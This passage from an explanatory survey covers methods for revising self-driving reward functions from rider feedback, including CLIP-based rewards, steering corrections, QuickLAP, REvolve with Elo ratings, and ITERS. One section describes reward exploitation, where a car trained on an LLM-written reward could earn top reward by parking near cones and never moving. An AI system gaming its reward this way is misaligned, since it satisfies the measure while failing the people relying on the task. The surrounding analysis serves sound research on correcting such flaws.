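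The score is coarse, however, because a slightly poor action and a dangerous one both get 0 if they differ from the LLM's choice. A correct action also gets 0 if the LLM is wrong, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not fully handle the LLM's mistakes. Adding the LLM's judgement to the safety and efficiency rewards raised the car's speed score from 0.55 to 0.75 but left its collision score unchanged. No riders took part, and the researchers present the method as a way to avoid human involvement.

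### Using a rider's choice to change the balance

Huang and colleagues list human feedback on the contrasting goals as future work, so the procedure described here is a proposal with no results to support it.

Suppose a rider watches two rides of equal length, and CLIP gives them these average similarities (the numbers are invented):

| | Desired sentence | Undesired sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Ride A | 0.26 | 0.21 |
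| Ride B | 0.27 | 0.24 |

With α and β both at 0.5, ride A scores 0.025 and ride B scores 0.015, so A wins. If the rider prefers B and the score is to agree with her, then

0.27α − 0.24β > 0.26α − 0.21β

which simplifies to 0.01α > 0.03β, or α > 3β. Since the weights add up to 1, α must be above 0.75.

Each such answer sets a limit on α, and several answers can narrow it down. Because people make mistakes, a system would do better to treat the limits as soft and fit α with the Bradley-Terry model. It would first have to multiply the scores by a constant, because a raw difference of 0.01 gives a predicted preference of only 50.25%. Multiplying by 300 raises it to 95%. The constant is unknown, so the system has to estimate it along with α from the answers.

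If one ride in a pair is better on both sentences, it scores higher under any positive weights, so the rider's choosing it gives no information about α. If she repeatedly chooses the ride that is worse on both, no allowed weights can explain her choices, which is a sign that the sentences have left out or misdescribed something she cares about.

The method is fragile because the similarities are close together. If ride B's advantage on the desired sentence were 0.02 instead of 0.01, the limit would drop from α > 3β to α > 1.5β. A change of 0.01 could easily come from the lighting or a passing lorry. The score also depends on the size of the model. When Huang and colleagues scored a side collision with a small version of CLIP, the score stayed near −0.02 throughout, but with the largest version it fell to −0.14.

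VLM-RL also limits the score, treating anything above 0 as 0, so rides A and B would both get the maximum target speed. Raising α to 0.8 makes this worse, because the rides then score 0.166 and 0.168, and almost any ordinary scene with similarities of this size would get the maximum speed too. Anyone who revises α therefore also has to reset the limits by scoring a sample of ordinary and dangerous scenes with the new weights.

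### When the complaint is about braking

Now suppose the rider preferred B because ride A braked harshly. Neither sentence mentions braking, but the system still infers that α should exceed 0.75. If it moves α to 0.8, the weight on looking like a collision falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The reward then discourages collisions less, and the car may brake just as hard on the next ride.

Asking the reason for her choice would reveal the mistake. The system would then have to change what the reward describes or measures.

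Changing the sentence to "the car brakes gently" is unlikely to be enough. A single image does not show braking, and Ye and colleagues point out that it may miss speed and acceleration. They also tried a video model that received the latest 30 frames. It survived 14 of 17 runs in the densest traffic, compared with 11 for the image version. DriveVLM-RL also uses several frames, but its example descriptions cover hazards on the road and would not record an uncomfortable stop.

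The car already measures its own speed, so the simplest remedy is to calculate its deceleration and add a factor for it to the reward. The existing factors may even encourage hard braking, because when a hazard appears and the target speed drops suddenly, the car loses reward at every step until its speed matches the target.

A braking factor must be designed carefully because the reward is the product of its factors. If harsh braking reduced this factor to 0, an emergency stop would get no reward even when it was needed. Engineers could give the factor a minimum of, say, 0.5, or switch it off when a collision is close.

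### Rewording the goal

Adding a sentence suits complaints about something visible that the existing sentences omit. Huang and colleagues give an example in which the car leaves the road. The image's similarity to both the desired and undesired sentences fell, so the combined score stayed almost flat. Both sentences were mainly about collisions, so an obvious revision is to add "a car has left the road" as another undesired sentence. In DriveVLM-RL, a rider's words could also be added to the list of ten example descriptions that guides the slower VLM. Huang and colleagues suggest, as future work, letting that list change during training.

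Riders often complain in negatives, such as "don't drive so close to the cones", and CLIP-style models tend to handle negation badly. Captions usually describe what is in a picture, not what is missing, so training does little to teach the model to distinguish "no cones" from "cones". An image full of cones may then match "there are no cones near the car" quite well. A safer approach is to describe the bad scene without negation, as in "a car is driving close to traffic cones", and use that as the undesired sentence. An LLM could rewrite the complaint and show the rider the result.

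VLM-RL's desired sentence includes "no car accidents". If the "no" has little effect on CLIP's encoding, that phrase effectively describes a crash. This might explain why the image's similarity to the desired sentence hardly fell during the side collision, though the example does not rule out other causes.

Engineers can test a new goal sentence before retraining by scoring a few dozen saved images, some showing the problem and some not. If the two groups' scores overlap, the sentence will give the car little guidance. If they separate well, the system can rescore stored driving with the new sentence, because VLM-RL keeps the images and calculates their rewards afterwards. The policy still needs more training before the rider notices any difference.

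## Adjusting reward weights from spoken remarks and steering corrections

When the reward is a weighted sum of features and a planner drives the car, a correction only has to change a few weights, but it is hard to work out which ones to change and by how much.

### Learning from a push

Robots that work near people usually treat a push as a disturbance, giving way while someone pushes and then returning to their planned path. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating the push as information instead. People push a robot because it is doing something wrong, which suggests that its reward weights are wrong.

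Their method estimates the path the person wanted by bending the planned path in the direction of the push. It then adds up each feature along both paths and changes that feature's weight:

change in weight = α × d

Here d is the feature's total on the corrected path minus its total on the planned path, and α sets the step size. If the corrected path has a higher total for a feature, that feature's weight increases.

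People are more likely to make a correction that increases the reward under their true weights, so raising a weight by x adds d × x to the log probability of the observed correction. But the old weight is probably close to the true one, so a change of x carries a penalty of x²/(2α). The best x maximizes d × x − x²/(2α). The slope, d − x/α, is zero at the maximum, which gives the rule x = α × d.

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the rule with ten people and a robot arm carrying a cup. The arm started with a wrong objective that made it tilt the cup, hold it too high above a table or carry it over a laptop. The learning arm needed less force and less time in contact than an arm that gave way and then resumed its old path, and its movement was closer to what was intended. Participants rated the learning arm's understanding of the task at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the other arm. They did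 not find it more predictable (4.7 compared with 4.9), and one said that after a hard enough push it seemed to "fall into another mode".

The test was easier than a drive past roadworks would be. All ten participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers had shown them the movement to teach. The reward had only two features, speed and the one that needed correcting, so the meaning of a push was fairly clear. Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge that with more features, a robot would have to infer which one the person was trying to correct.

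### Why a swerve also lowers the weight on lane keeping

Suppose the rider steers away from the cones. The corrected path scores 0.4 higher on distance to cones and 0.5 lower on lane keeping (invented values). With α = 1, the weight on distance to cones rises by 0.4 and the weight on lane keeping falls by 0.5.

She left the lane only because the free space was on the other side of the line, but the update changes the lane weight more than the cone weight. On an empty road a kilometre later, the cone weight has no effect because there are no cones. The lower lane weight still applies, so the car may drift, and she has to correct that too.

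Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, call this *unintended learning*. They update only the weight of the feature most closely related to the correction, assuming that people usually mean to change one thing. This works only if the system picks the right feature. Here, a system that picked the feature with the largest change would update the lane-keeping weight and leave the cone weight alone, the opposite of what the rider wanted.

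*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) interprets several corrections together instead of one at a time. That could help if the rider steers out around the cones and then back into her lane, because the return suggests the lane still matters to her. But waiting for several corrections would take longer than asking her or listening to what she says as she turns the wheel.

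### Earlier work on spoken instructions

In *Incorporating Voice Instructions in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Wang, Zhang and Yang (2022) let a person coach a simulated car by voice. To find out what coaches say, they asked six people who knew machine learning to watch videos of simulated driving and talk as if teaching a learner. Most remarks were commands or judgements.

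A command briefly replaced the policy's action. "Take a right", for example, set the steering to 0.2. The system converted each judgement to a number, from 30 for "Cool!" to −30 for "What are you doing?", then refitted the weights on speed, lane position and heading to bring the reward closer to that number. Because speech recognition takes time, the system applied the judgement to an earlier moment in the drive. It then carried the new weights forward until the next remark.

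In CARLA, the coached car completed all 100 lane-following runs, compared with 60 for the same learning method without speech. With pedestrians and other vehicles, it avoided a crash in 73 runs out of 100, compared with 57. These results don't show whether the coach's judgements helped, because the coach could also give commands. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to turning at junctions, where the coach could correct the policy by talking the car through a manoeuvre it rarely found by trial and error.

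As with the swerve, a judgement such as "What are you doing?" does not show which of the three weights is at fault, because many combinations of them produce the same score. Wang and colleagues recorded remarks that would narrow it down, such as "Watch out the grass!", but gave the system no way to use them.

### How QuickLAP combines the two

Abi Nader and colleagues presented QuickLAP at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in 2026. The system uses the rider's words to determine how much of her steering to learn from. Each time she intervenes, it makes two calls to an LLM (GPT-4o in the experiments).

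One call produces a *mask*, which marks each feature as relevant or irrelevant to the remark. The other proposes a *shift*, μ, for each weight, with a confidence between 0 and 1. Both prompts contain the rider's words and a list of how much her steering changed each feature. The prompt for the shift also includes the current weights.

The mask sets the *prior precision* L, which measures how firmly a weight stays at its old value. L is low for relevant features and high for the rest. The confidence sets the *language variance* v, which measures how far the true shift may lie from μ, so high confidence gives a small v.

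For each feature, the system looks for the change x that best fits all the evidence. On a logarithmic scale, the fit is

d × x − (L/2) × x² − (μ − x)²/2v

The first two terms are those of Bajcsy and colleagues, with L in place of 1/α. The last is a penalty for departing from the shift that the LLM proposed. At the peak, the slope is zero:

d − L × x + (μ − x)/v = 0

Multiplying by v and collecting the terms in x gives the update:

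x = (v × d + μ) / (L × v + 1)

If the LLM's output has no uncertainty, v is 0 and the change is μ, so the steering has no effect. As that uncertainty grows, v grows and the change approaches d/L, the rule for steering alone.

### Two remarks with the same swerve

The swerve around the cones shows what the words add. In these examples, v = (1 − confidence)/(confidence + 0.01), and L is 0.909 for a relevant feature and 10 for an irrelevant one. The shifts, confidences and constants are invented.

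"Stay away from the cones" is specific. Suppose the LLM marks only the cones as relevant and proposes a shift of 1 with a confidence of 0.9, so that v is 0.11. The cone weight changes by

(0.11 × 0.4 + 1) / (0.909 × 0.11 + 1) = 1.044/1.1 = +0.95

For lane keeping, the LLM proposes no shift and has no confidence, so v is 100. The change is

(100 × −0.5 + 0) / (10 × 100 + 1) = −50/1001 = −0.05

"Be careful" could refer to the cones or the lane. Suppose the LLM marks both features and has a confidence of 0.2, and the shift is 0.3 for the cones and 0 for the lane.

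| What the rider does | Change in cone weight | Change in lane weight |
|---|---|---|
| Steers without speaking | +0.44 | −0.55 |
| Steers and says "Be careful" | +0.41 | −0.43 |
| Steers and says "Stay away from the cones" | +0.95 | −0.05 |

With these values, the vague remark barely helps. The specific one doubles the intended change and removes most of the unintended one.

The paper gives the formula for v without squares in its main text and with squares in its appendix. With squares, the values for "Be careful" would be about +0.43 and −0.51, even closer to those for steering alone.

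Two settings in the experiments make the real system stricter than this example. Abi Nader and colleagues used constants that put L at about a million for irrelevant features, which effectively freezes their weights. This protects the lane weight, but if the mask wrongly leaves out a feature, neither the steering nor the proposed shift can normally change that feature's weight. They also limited each shift to five times the size of d. If the rider says "slow down" while only turning the wheel, d for speed is about 0, so her words have almost no effect on the speed weight.

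### Results with simulated riders

Abi Nader and colleagues ran 600 driving simulations on four roads. The simulated rider's true weight on distance to cones was 13 to 16 times its weight on lane keeping. The rider intervened up to four times per drive. Each time, it followed the path the planner would have chosen with the true weights and made one of six remarks.

The researchers measured the error between the learned and true weights after scaling both, so only their relative sizes mattered. The table gives this error after four interventions, and lower is better. The middle column shows results for a version that used the mask but not the proposed shift.

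| Road | Steering only | Steering and mask | QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, one cone | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Two lanes, cone and puddle | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Three lanes, cone, puddle and car | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Four lanes, several of each | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

QuickLAP had the lowest error on every road, and its error after one intervention was lower than that of the other two methods after four. The abstract claims a reduction of more than 70%. The reduction compared with using steering alone was 70% and 87% on the two simplest roads, but 23% and 35% on the others. The lowest error, 0.08, is also the least certain result, with a standard error of 0.11 across the remarks.

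Specific remarks worked better than vague ones. Averaged over the roads, the error was 0.17 with "Steer clear of the cone", 0.28 with "Be careful", and 0.51 with steering alone. Adding even the vague remark nearly halved the error, far more than the worked example suggests. This is probably because the prompt showed how the steering had changed each feature, so the LLM could infer that the rider meant the cones. When the researchers removed this information from the prompt, the error rose considerably.

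### Results with people

The researchers then ran a pilot study in which 12 expert users taught a simulated robot arm using a 3D mouse and a microphone. QuickLAP and a version that left d out of the update did about equally well, and both ended with a lower error than learning from physical corrections alone.

The larger study had 15 non-expert participants, who used a gaming wheel and pedals to correct a simulated car. They first watched the driving they were meant to teach, then made their corrections, then watched what the car had learned. Each person tried three methods, each on a different road. The pairing of methods and roads was counterbalanced across participants, so only about five people tried each method on a given road.

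| | Steering only | Language only | QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in weights | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Overall rank (3 is best) | 1.67 | 1.80 | 2.53 |
| Understandable | 2.03 | 3.40 | 3.83 |
| Collaborative | 2.40 | 3.23 | 3.50 |
| Easy to use | 2.00 | 2.17 | 2.53 |
| Predictable | 2.30 | 2.37 | 2.80 |

QuickLAP had significantly lower error than steering only (p = 0.040) and language only (p = 0.015). Participants also ranked it above both (p = 0.022 and p = 0.048). They found it more understandable and more collaborative than steering only (p = 0.023 and p = 0.029). The differences in ease of use and predictability were not significant, and QuickLAP scored below the middle of the seven-point scale on both.

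These results favour QuickLAP, but several of the p-values are close to the usual 0.05 threshold, and in a group of 15 a few different answers could have changed the conclusion. The improvement was also much smaller than in simulation. QuickLAP cut the error by 21% compared with steering only, whereas the average cut for simulated riders on the same three roads was 54%. The novices' error with QuickLAP, 0.46, was about the same as the simulated riders' average with steering alone, 0.45.

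Abi Nader and colleagues suggest that people saw no difference in ease of use or predictability because they gave feedback in the same way for every method. That could well explain the result for ease of use, but predictability may be a more general problem, since Bajcsy and colleagues found no improvement in it either. When a car changes its weights during a drive, the rider can only infer the new values from how the car behaves.

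### Why language alone worked only in simulation

On the four-lane road in simulation, the language-only version had an error of 0.20, and the full method had 0.21. The name "language-only" is slightly misleading, because this version removed d from the update but still gave the LLM the d values in its prompt. The simulated steering was also ideal, since the planner produced it using the true weights. The LLM therefore received a clean summary of what the rider wanted, along with a remark about avoiding something, so the similar errors don't show that a rider could rely on speech without steering.

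Novices often said things like "move to the right lane", which does not correspond to any of the reward features. One told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while accidentally steering towards it.

When a remark is hard to interpret, the full method can rely on the steering instead. With the worked example's values for "Be careful", the cone weight rises by 0.41 when d is included, but by only 0.3/4.46, or 0.07, when it is not. Abi Nader and colleagues attribute QuickLAP's advantage with novices to this use of steering. Their explanation is plausible and could be checked against the LLM's confidence scores for the novices' remarks.

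The formula can also help when the steering is wrong. If the rider says "stay away from the cones" but steers towards them, d is −0.4. Steering alone would lower the cone weight by 0.44. With the confident remark, the weight instead rises by (−0.044 + 1)/1.1, or 0.87. QuickLAP reports that its method coped with the contradictory participant, but does not measure how well it handles contradictions in general.

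### How far the car travels before the weights change

In the user studies, the system took 2.8 to 6 seconds to process a spoken remark. Recording took about 1 second, transcription took 1 to 2 seconds, and the two LLM calls, which ran one after the other, took 0.4 to 1.5 seconds each.

At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), a car would travel about 39 to 83 metres before the new weights took effect, which is enough to pass a small roadworks site. The rider is holding the wheel, so she can still avoid the first cones. But if she lets go after a second or two, the car plans with the old weights again and may steer back towards the cones.

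The simulations did not include this problem. They ran at 30 steps per second, with 30 to 35 steps between interventions. If one step is a thirtieth of a second, the next intervention started just over a second after the last one ended, sooner than the system in the user studies could have processed a remark.

Abi Nader and colleagues expect that smaller models and transcription inside the car could cut the delay to under a second. That figure can only cover processing, since the rider also needs about a second to speak. The system could also apply the steering-only update immediately and replace it when the LLM finishes. The lane weight would then be wrong for a few seconds instead of permanently.

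### What happens if the assumptions fail

Like any weighted reward, QuickLAP's cannot represent a preference about something that none of its features measures. In the driving experiments, the features were speed, lane position, staying on the road, and distance to cones, cars and puddles. The speed feature measures how close the car is to a target speed. If the rider brakes beside some workers and asks the car to slow down near them, d is negative and the update lowers the weight on keeping to that speed. The lower weight applies on every road, with or without workers, and it weakens the penalty for driving too fast as much as for driving too slowly. Abi Nader and colleagues suggest generating features automatically as future work.

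The derivation also assumes that the LLM's proposed shifts are right on average and that its confidence reflects their accuracy. The prompt includes the instruction to "be conservative", but the formula cannot detect overconfidence. Suppose the rider says "Stay away!" near a cone and a puddle, and the LLM interprets this as referring to the puddle, with a confidence of 0.9. If her steering increased the puddle feature by only 0.2 and the LLM proposes a shift of 1, the puddle weight rises by 0.93, compared with 0.22 from steering alone.

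The formula may also count the evidence from the steering twice. It adds d and μ as if they came from separate sources, but the LLM's input already includes d when it proposes μ. When the remark is vague, nearly all the information in μ may come from the steering, so the system would treat one ambiguous swerve as two pieces of evidence that agree.

Abi Nader and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested calibration separately, and suggest changing the confidence scores to see how much the results differ. Researchers could also collect remarks from riders whose preferences they already know, then check whether the shifts proposed with high confidence are more accurate than the others.

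Both QuickLAP studies showed people the behaviour they were to teach, as Bajcsy and colleagues had done with the robot arm. This gave the researchers true weights to measure the error against, but it also meant that participants were copying a target instead of expressing their own taste. Abi Nader and colleagues consider a single target realistic for driving, because people often follow the same road rules. Those rules require a driver to avoid the cones but leave open much of how widely and how gently to pass them. A rider with no target to copy might steer less consistently than these participants and, like many of the students in the study by Basu and colleagues, want the car to drive in a different style from her own.

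## Rewriting the reward program after people judge the driving

When the reward is a program, developers can add a line of code to address the rider's complaint about speed near the workers. They then have to train a policy on the changed program to see whether the new line worked.

### From a sentence to code

Given the goal "drive smoothly and keep well clear of roadworks" and a list of variables, an LLM might write this program (an invented example):

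```python
def reward(accel, cone_distance, collided):
    smooth = 1 - min(abs(accel) / 3, 1)
    clear = min(cone_distance / 2, 1)
    crash = -10 if collided else 0
    return smooth + clear + crash
```

The smoothness term falls from 1 to 0 as acceleration or braking approaches 3 metres per second squared. The clearance term reaches 1 when the nearest cone is 2 metres away. The LLM chose both numbers because the sentence contained neither.

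This program gives a car parked 2 metres from the cones 2 points at every step, the highest possible reward, with no risk of a crash. Training could therefore produce a car that never moves, an example of reward exploitation. People may well notice this flaw sooner by watching the car than by reading the code.

If the feedback is that the car never moves, the LLM can add a term for progress. If the next complaint is that the car goes too fast past the workers, it can add another:

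```python
progress = min(speed / speed_limit, 1)
workers = -max(speed - 5, 0) / 5 if worker_distance < 15 else 0
```

Both terms are part of the sum. Suppose the limit is 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. Passing the workers at that speed earns 1 for progress and loses 1.78 on the new term, a total of −0.78 per step. Slowing to 5 metres per second earns a total of 0.36 per step. The new term is 0 when the car is more than 15 metres from every worker, so the car can return to its ordinary speed there. QuickLAP's weight on a target speed could not limit the slowdown to the area near workers.

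The second revision depends on `worker_distance` being in the list of variables. Without it, the LLM could at best write a proxy, such as rewarding slower driving near cones, which would miss workers who have walked away from the cones.

Text2Reward and Eureka, both from 2023, used LLMs in this way for simulated robots. With Text2Reward, a person can describe what is wrong with the robot's behaviour, and the LLM rewrites the program. Eureka generates a batch of programs, trains a policy on each, and has the LLM improve the best program. It usually uses training statistics as feedback, but it can also use human comments. One of its rewards helped train a simulated hand to spin a pen.

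Both searches are *greedy*, meaning they build on a single program at a time. Suppose the best program makes the car brake gently but ignore workers, while another makes it slow for workers but brake harshly. A greedy search discards the second program, including the part that makes the car slow for workers.

### One generation of REvolve

Hazra and colleagues tried to avoid that loss in REvolve by developing many programs side by side. They borrowed the method from evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly vary a population of candidates and favour the better ones. In the driving experiment, each generation went through these steps:

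1. GPT-4 Turbo writes 16 reward programs. Each is a sum of components, and the LLM decides how many to include and how to calculate them.
2. The researchers train one policy on each program for 500,000 steps in AirSim, a driving simulator.
3. Ten people each watch 20 pairs of videos and choose the better drive in each pair. They can also tick comments about what was good or bad.
4. The system converts the choices into a rating for each policy, and the ticked comments into text for the LLM.
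5. The LLM produces the next programs by *mutation*, which changes one existing program, or by *crossover*, which combines parts of two. Each method has a 50% chance of being used.
6. *Selection* favours programs with higher ratings. The programs belong to 13 separate groups, and occasional *migration* moves programs between them. This keeps the population varied, so that one early success doesn't crowd out other ideas.

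The researchers repeated the cycle for seven generations, which required training 112 policies. To make GPT-4 less likely to copy a published reward from memory, they gave the variables unusual names and did not mention the simulator.

In the roadworks example, crossover could take the smoothness term from the gentle program and the worker term from the cautious one. Randomly splicing two programs would usually break the code, but an LLM can match up the variables and return a program that runs. In a driving test, mutation and crossover together worked better than crossover alone, which worked better than mutation alone.

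Viewers rate a reward program indirectly, by judging the driving of a policy trained on it. If only one policy is trained on each program, a good program can get a poor rating because its training went badly, and the LLM may then rewrite code that was already right. If the simulator recorded the variables the programs use during each drive, every program could score both drives in a judged pair, including drives by policies trained on other programs. A program that already scores the preferred drive higher may need better training instead of a rewrite. This check needs no extra training or human judgements.

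### Turning choices into Elo ratings

REvolve rates its policies with the Elo system, which Arpad Elo developed for chess players. Each policy starts at 1500. Before a comparison, the ratings give the probability that policy A will win:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

After the comparison, the rating changes by

K × (result − P(A wins))

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the step. When two policies at 1500 meet, each has a 50% chance. With K = 32, the winner gains 32 × 0.5 = 16 points and the loser drops 16, so they end at 1516 and 1484. If the same policy wins a second time, it gains only 14.5 points, because the ratings already favoured it. If it loses, it drops 17.5.

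The Elo probability formula is the Bradley-Terry model of preference comparisons with a different scale, where 174 Elo points equal a reward difference of 1. But a reward model can score any drive, while an Elo rating applies to only one policy, so REvolve needs new human judgements for every new program.

The winner gains as many rating points as the loser loses, so the average rating never changes. If each generation starts again at 1500, every generation averages 1500, however much the driving has improved. Hazra and colleagues tracked progress with a separate *fitness score*, a hand-designed formula that covers factors such as collisions, speed and distance.

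### How much of a rating is chance

Ten people judging 20 pairs each produce 200 judgements per generation. Each judgement compares two of the 16 policies, so each policy appears in about 25. A rough calculation shows that luck matters a good deal with so few judgements.

Suppose all 16 policies are equally good, so that every choice is a coin toss, and K is 32. Each judgement then moves a rating up or down by about 16 points. If these moves were independent, 25 of them would give a standard deviation of 16 × √25 = 80 points. The actual spread is smaller because a policy with a high rating gains less from a win than it loses from a defeat. On average, each judgement pulls the rating back by about 4.6% of its distance from 1500. The variance after n judgements is therefore about

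16² × (1 − 0.954^(2n)) / (1 − 0.954²)

With n = 25, the standard deviation is about 51 points, so the best of 16 identical policies would typically finish near 1590 and the worst near 1410.

Only large differences between policies will be detectable through this noise. If 57% of people prefer one policy to another, the true gap between their ratings is 50 points. After 25 judgements each, the worse policy would still have the higher rating about three times in ten. An evolutionary search can tolerate some of these mistakes because it keeps many programs, but the top-rated program in a generation may have ranked first by luck.

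With K fixed at 32, the latest few results always count heavily, so the standard deviation levels off at about 53 points however many judgements are collected. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the judgements together would avoid this. With 100 judgements per policy, its error would be about 35 points, and the order of the judgements would not matter.

### What people preferred in AirSim

After the search, Hazra and colleagues asked a new group of people to compare drives by the best policy from each method. Using new judges was sensible because the ratings that had picked the winners were partly luck. The comparison also included a human expert driving with a simulator wheel and a policy trained on a hand-written reward, whose weights the researchers had tuned by exhaustive search. The last column converts the ratings into the share of comparisons each driver should win against the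 policy trained on the hand-written reward.

| Driver | Elo rating | Expected wins against hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 1586 | 75% |
| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 | 74% |
| REvolve, automatic feedback | 1529 | 68% |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 64% |
| Eureka, automatic feedback | 1411 | 52% |
| Hand-written reward | 1397 | – |

The 11-point gap between REvolve and the human expert is too small to mean much. It doesn't show that the car drove almost as well as a person, especially since Elo ratings start equal and take many comparisons to separate. REvolve's 76-point lead over Eureka is also uncertain. If the earlier estimate of chance variation applies here, two equally good policies would end up at least that far apart nearly 30% of the time. REvolve's 178-point lead over the hand-written reward is much harder to explain by chance, since equally good policies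 would differ by that much less than 2% of the time.

The researchers also tested the methods on a simulated running humanoid and on a robot hand opening a door. In all three tasks, including driving, human feedback beat automatic feedback for both REvolve and Eureka, and REvolve beat Eureka with either kind of feedback. This consistency is more convincing than any single gap. The results are not fully independent, and each search had only two random seeds (two repetitions with different random starting conditions), but chance alone would be unlikely to produce the same ordering every time.

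In the automatic versions, no person judged the driving during the search. The fitness formula replaced the Elo ratings, and statistics about each component of the reward replaced the ticked comments. Because both changed at once, the experiment cannot show whether people's choices or their comments made the difference. Running REvolve once with human choices and reward statistics, and once with the fitness formula and human comments, would separate the two effects.

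The version with human feedback also scored higher on the fitness formula, even though the automatic version was optimised directly for it. Its advantage therefore wasn't limited to the ratings of human judges, who might be expected to favour programs selected by human judges. The comments probably helped, because people can report in a comment that the car swerved, while a statistic might show only that the smoothness component stayed low throughout training.

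### New roads and busier traffic

A program that people have revised repeatedly on one road may overfit to it. Hazra and colleagues therefore took the best REvolve program to two new AirSim environments and trained new policies on it from scratch. One had lanes, a different landscape and similar traffic. The other had more cars, all moving. The table gives the fitness score and the average number of steps before the drive ended.

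| | New landscape: fitness | Steps out of 1,500 | Busy traffic: fitness | Steps out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 0.71 | 710 | 0.48 | 71 |
| Eureka | 0.73 | 759 | 0.57 | 99 |
| REvolve | 0.86 | 1,146 | 0.68 | 135 |
| Human expert | 0.95 | 1,500 | 0.75 | 1,000 |

The car trained with REvolve's reward did best of the three trained cars in both the new landscape and busy traffic. In the new landscape it completed about three quarters of the drive on average, which is fairly good for a reward developed elsewhere. In busy traffic it failed early, lasting 135 of 1,000 steps.

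The fitness score barely reflects this failure. The human expert finished the drive and scored 0.75, while the REvolve car covered less than a seventh of it and scored 0.68. A formula that gives such different drives similar scores is a weak measure of progress, and Hazra and colleagues used the same kind of formula to show that REvolve improved from one generation to the next. The human ratings from the original environment are noisy but provide better evidence.

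Hazra and colleagues suggest that the policy's vision system sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars. If so, the fault is in the policy, and revising the reward would not fix it. All three trained cars failed early regardless of their reward, which fits that explanation but doesn't rule out a flaw that all three rewards share.

### What a round costs

Training one generation in AirSim took about 50 hours on 16 A100s, which are processors for machine learning. Seven generations would take about 350 hours, or about two weeks. The improvement had levelled off by the fifth generation, so stopping there would have saved about four days.

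Each revision in REvolve takes two days, which is too slow for a rider who wants more room at the next roadworks but suits a developer preparing a reward before cars go into use. Each generation also pools the views of ten people. If those people disagree about how cautious a car should be, the resulting program may not match what any of them wanted.

The human work was much lighter, at 200 judgements per generation and 1,400 in total. Hazra and colleagues say a learned reward model needs far more data than this, based on the sizes of other preference datasets. They did not train a reward model on the judgements they collected, so the experiment cannot show which approach uses human judgements more efficiently.

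Comparing dataset sizes does not replace that test well, because the number of answers needed depends on what the system has to learn. Bıyık and colleagues asked each person only 15 questions per method to adjust a reward with a few weights, while a neural network that judges driving from raw video might need many thousands. REvolve's LLM has also already learned about driving from text, which a reward model trained from scratch would have to learn from people's answers.

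A fair comparison would use the same 1,400 judgements three ways: to guide REvolve, to train a neural reward model, and to fit the weights of a reward that an LLM wrote once. If fitting the weights worked as well as REvolve, most of the benefit would come from the LLM's first draft and a few good weights, and developers could skip most of the 112 training runs.

### Adding a correction instead of rewriting

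Developers can also keep the original reward unchanged and add a penalty for behaviour that people dislike. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, ITERS, which uses no LLM.

The system trains a policy for a while and then shows the user the ten drives that score highest under the current reward. These are a good choice because a policy that has learned to exploit the reward is likely to do so in its highest-scoring drives, and a random sample might miss it.

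The user marks the start and end of any unwanted behaviour and explains what was wrong with it. They can name a feature such as speed, point to the actions, or give a rule, such as that the behaviour is unwanted if speed changes more than a certain number of times. The system then makes 10,000 variations of the marked stretch, keeping what the user called important and randomising the rest. For example, if the user marks a stretch of weaving and names the car's sideways position, the variations keep the weaving path but change the speed and surrounding traffic. This teaches the system to recognise weaving in other situations.

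A neural network learns from these variations to predict how many times the user has marked similar behaviour. Training then continues with the reward

new reward = original reward − λ × predicted number of marks

where λ sets the strength of the correction. (The paper prints a plus sign but describes the term as a penalty.) With λ = 2, behaviour that the user has marked three times costs about 6 points. The penalty grows each time the user marks the behaviour again, so a mild correction can become stronger if the car ignores it.

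Gajcin and colleagues tested the method with simulated users on three tasks, deliberately leaving something out of each task's starting reward. In a small grid, the original reward penalised moving forward but not turning, so the agent turned on the spot and never reached its goal. An average of three marks fixed this. In a stock-ordering task, 4.3 marks were enough to stop the agent from ordering too often.

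The driving task needed about 123. The car drove on a simulated four-lane motorway, and the simulated user disliked more than two lane changes within five steps. After 50 rounds with λ = 2, the car changed lanes about as rarely as one trained with the correct reward. With λ at 0.5 or 1, the correction was too weak to reduce the lane changes in that time. The researchers found the right value by trying several, which they could do because they knew the correct behaviour. In the grid, doubling λ from its best value slowed learning, apparently because the penalty discouraged good actions too.

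The paper's conclusion that a handful of marked drives is enough applies only to the two simpler tasks. Even the figure of 123 understates the effort for a person, who would have to watch ten drives in each of 50 rounds to find the stretches worth marking. A program did this instantly for the simulated user.

The average number of lane changes is also an incomplete measure. The car observes its current position and speed and those of nearby vehicles, but not its own recent lane changes, which determine the penalty. It may therefore learn to change lanes less often, even when it should overtake.

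### Choosing between a rewrite and a correction

A correction can teach the network too broad a rule. Suppose the rider marks the stretch where the car passed the workers too fast and gives speed as the reason. ITERS keeps the speed and randomises everything else, including the distance to the workers, so the network may learn to penalise that speed everywhere. To prevent this, the rider would need to give a rule that mentions both speed and distance, such as "faster than 5 metres per second within 15 metres of a worker".

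But once she has stated such a rule, the network may be unnecessary. The rule is already almost a line of code, so an engineer or an LLM could add it to the reward directly. The stock-ordering experiment has this weakness. The simulated user supplied the exact rule that the reward lacked, and the system then generated thousands of examples to teach that rule to a network.

A learned correction makes more sense than a rewrite when the user can point to bad driving but cannot say exactly what is wrong with it. It also leaves the original code intact, whereas an LLM that rewrites the whole program might weaken the collision term while adding one for workers. However, the correction's penalty can still outweigh the collision term if it becomes too strong. The main advantage of a rewrite is that people can read it. They can see that the worker term applies within 15 metres and object if that distance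 is too short, but a correction network outputs only a number.

Neither method helps if the car's observations do not distinguish workers from other objects.

### Keeping the code and tuning its numbers

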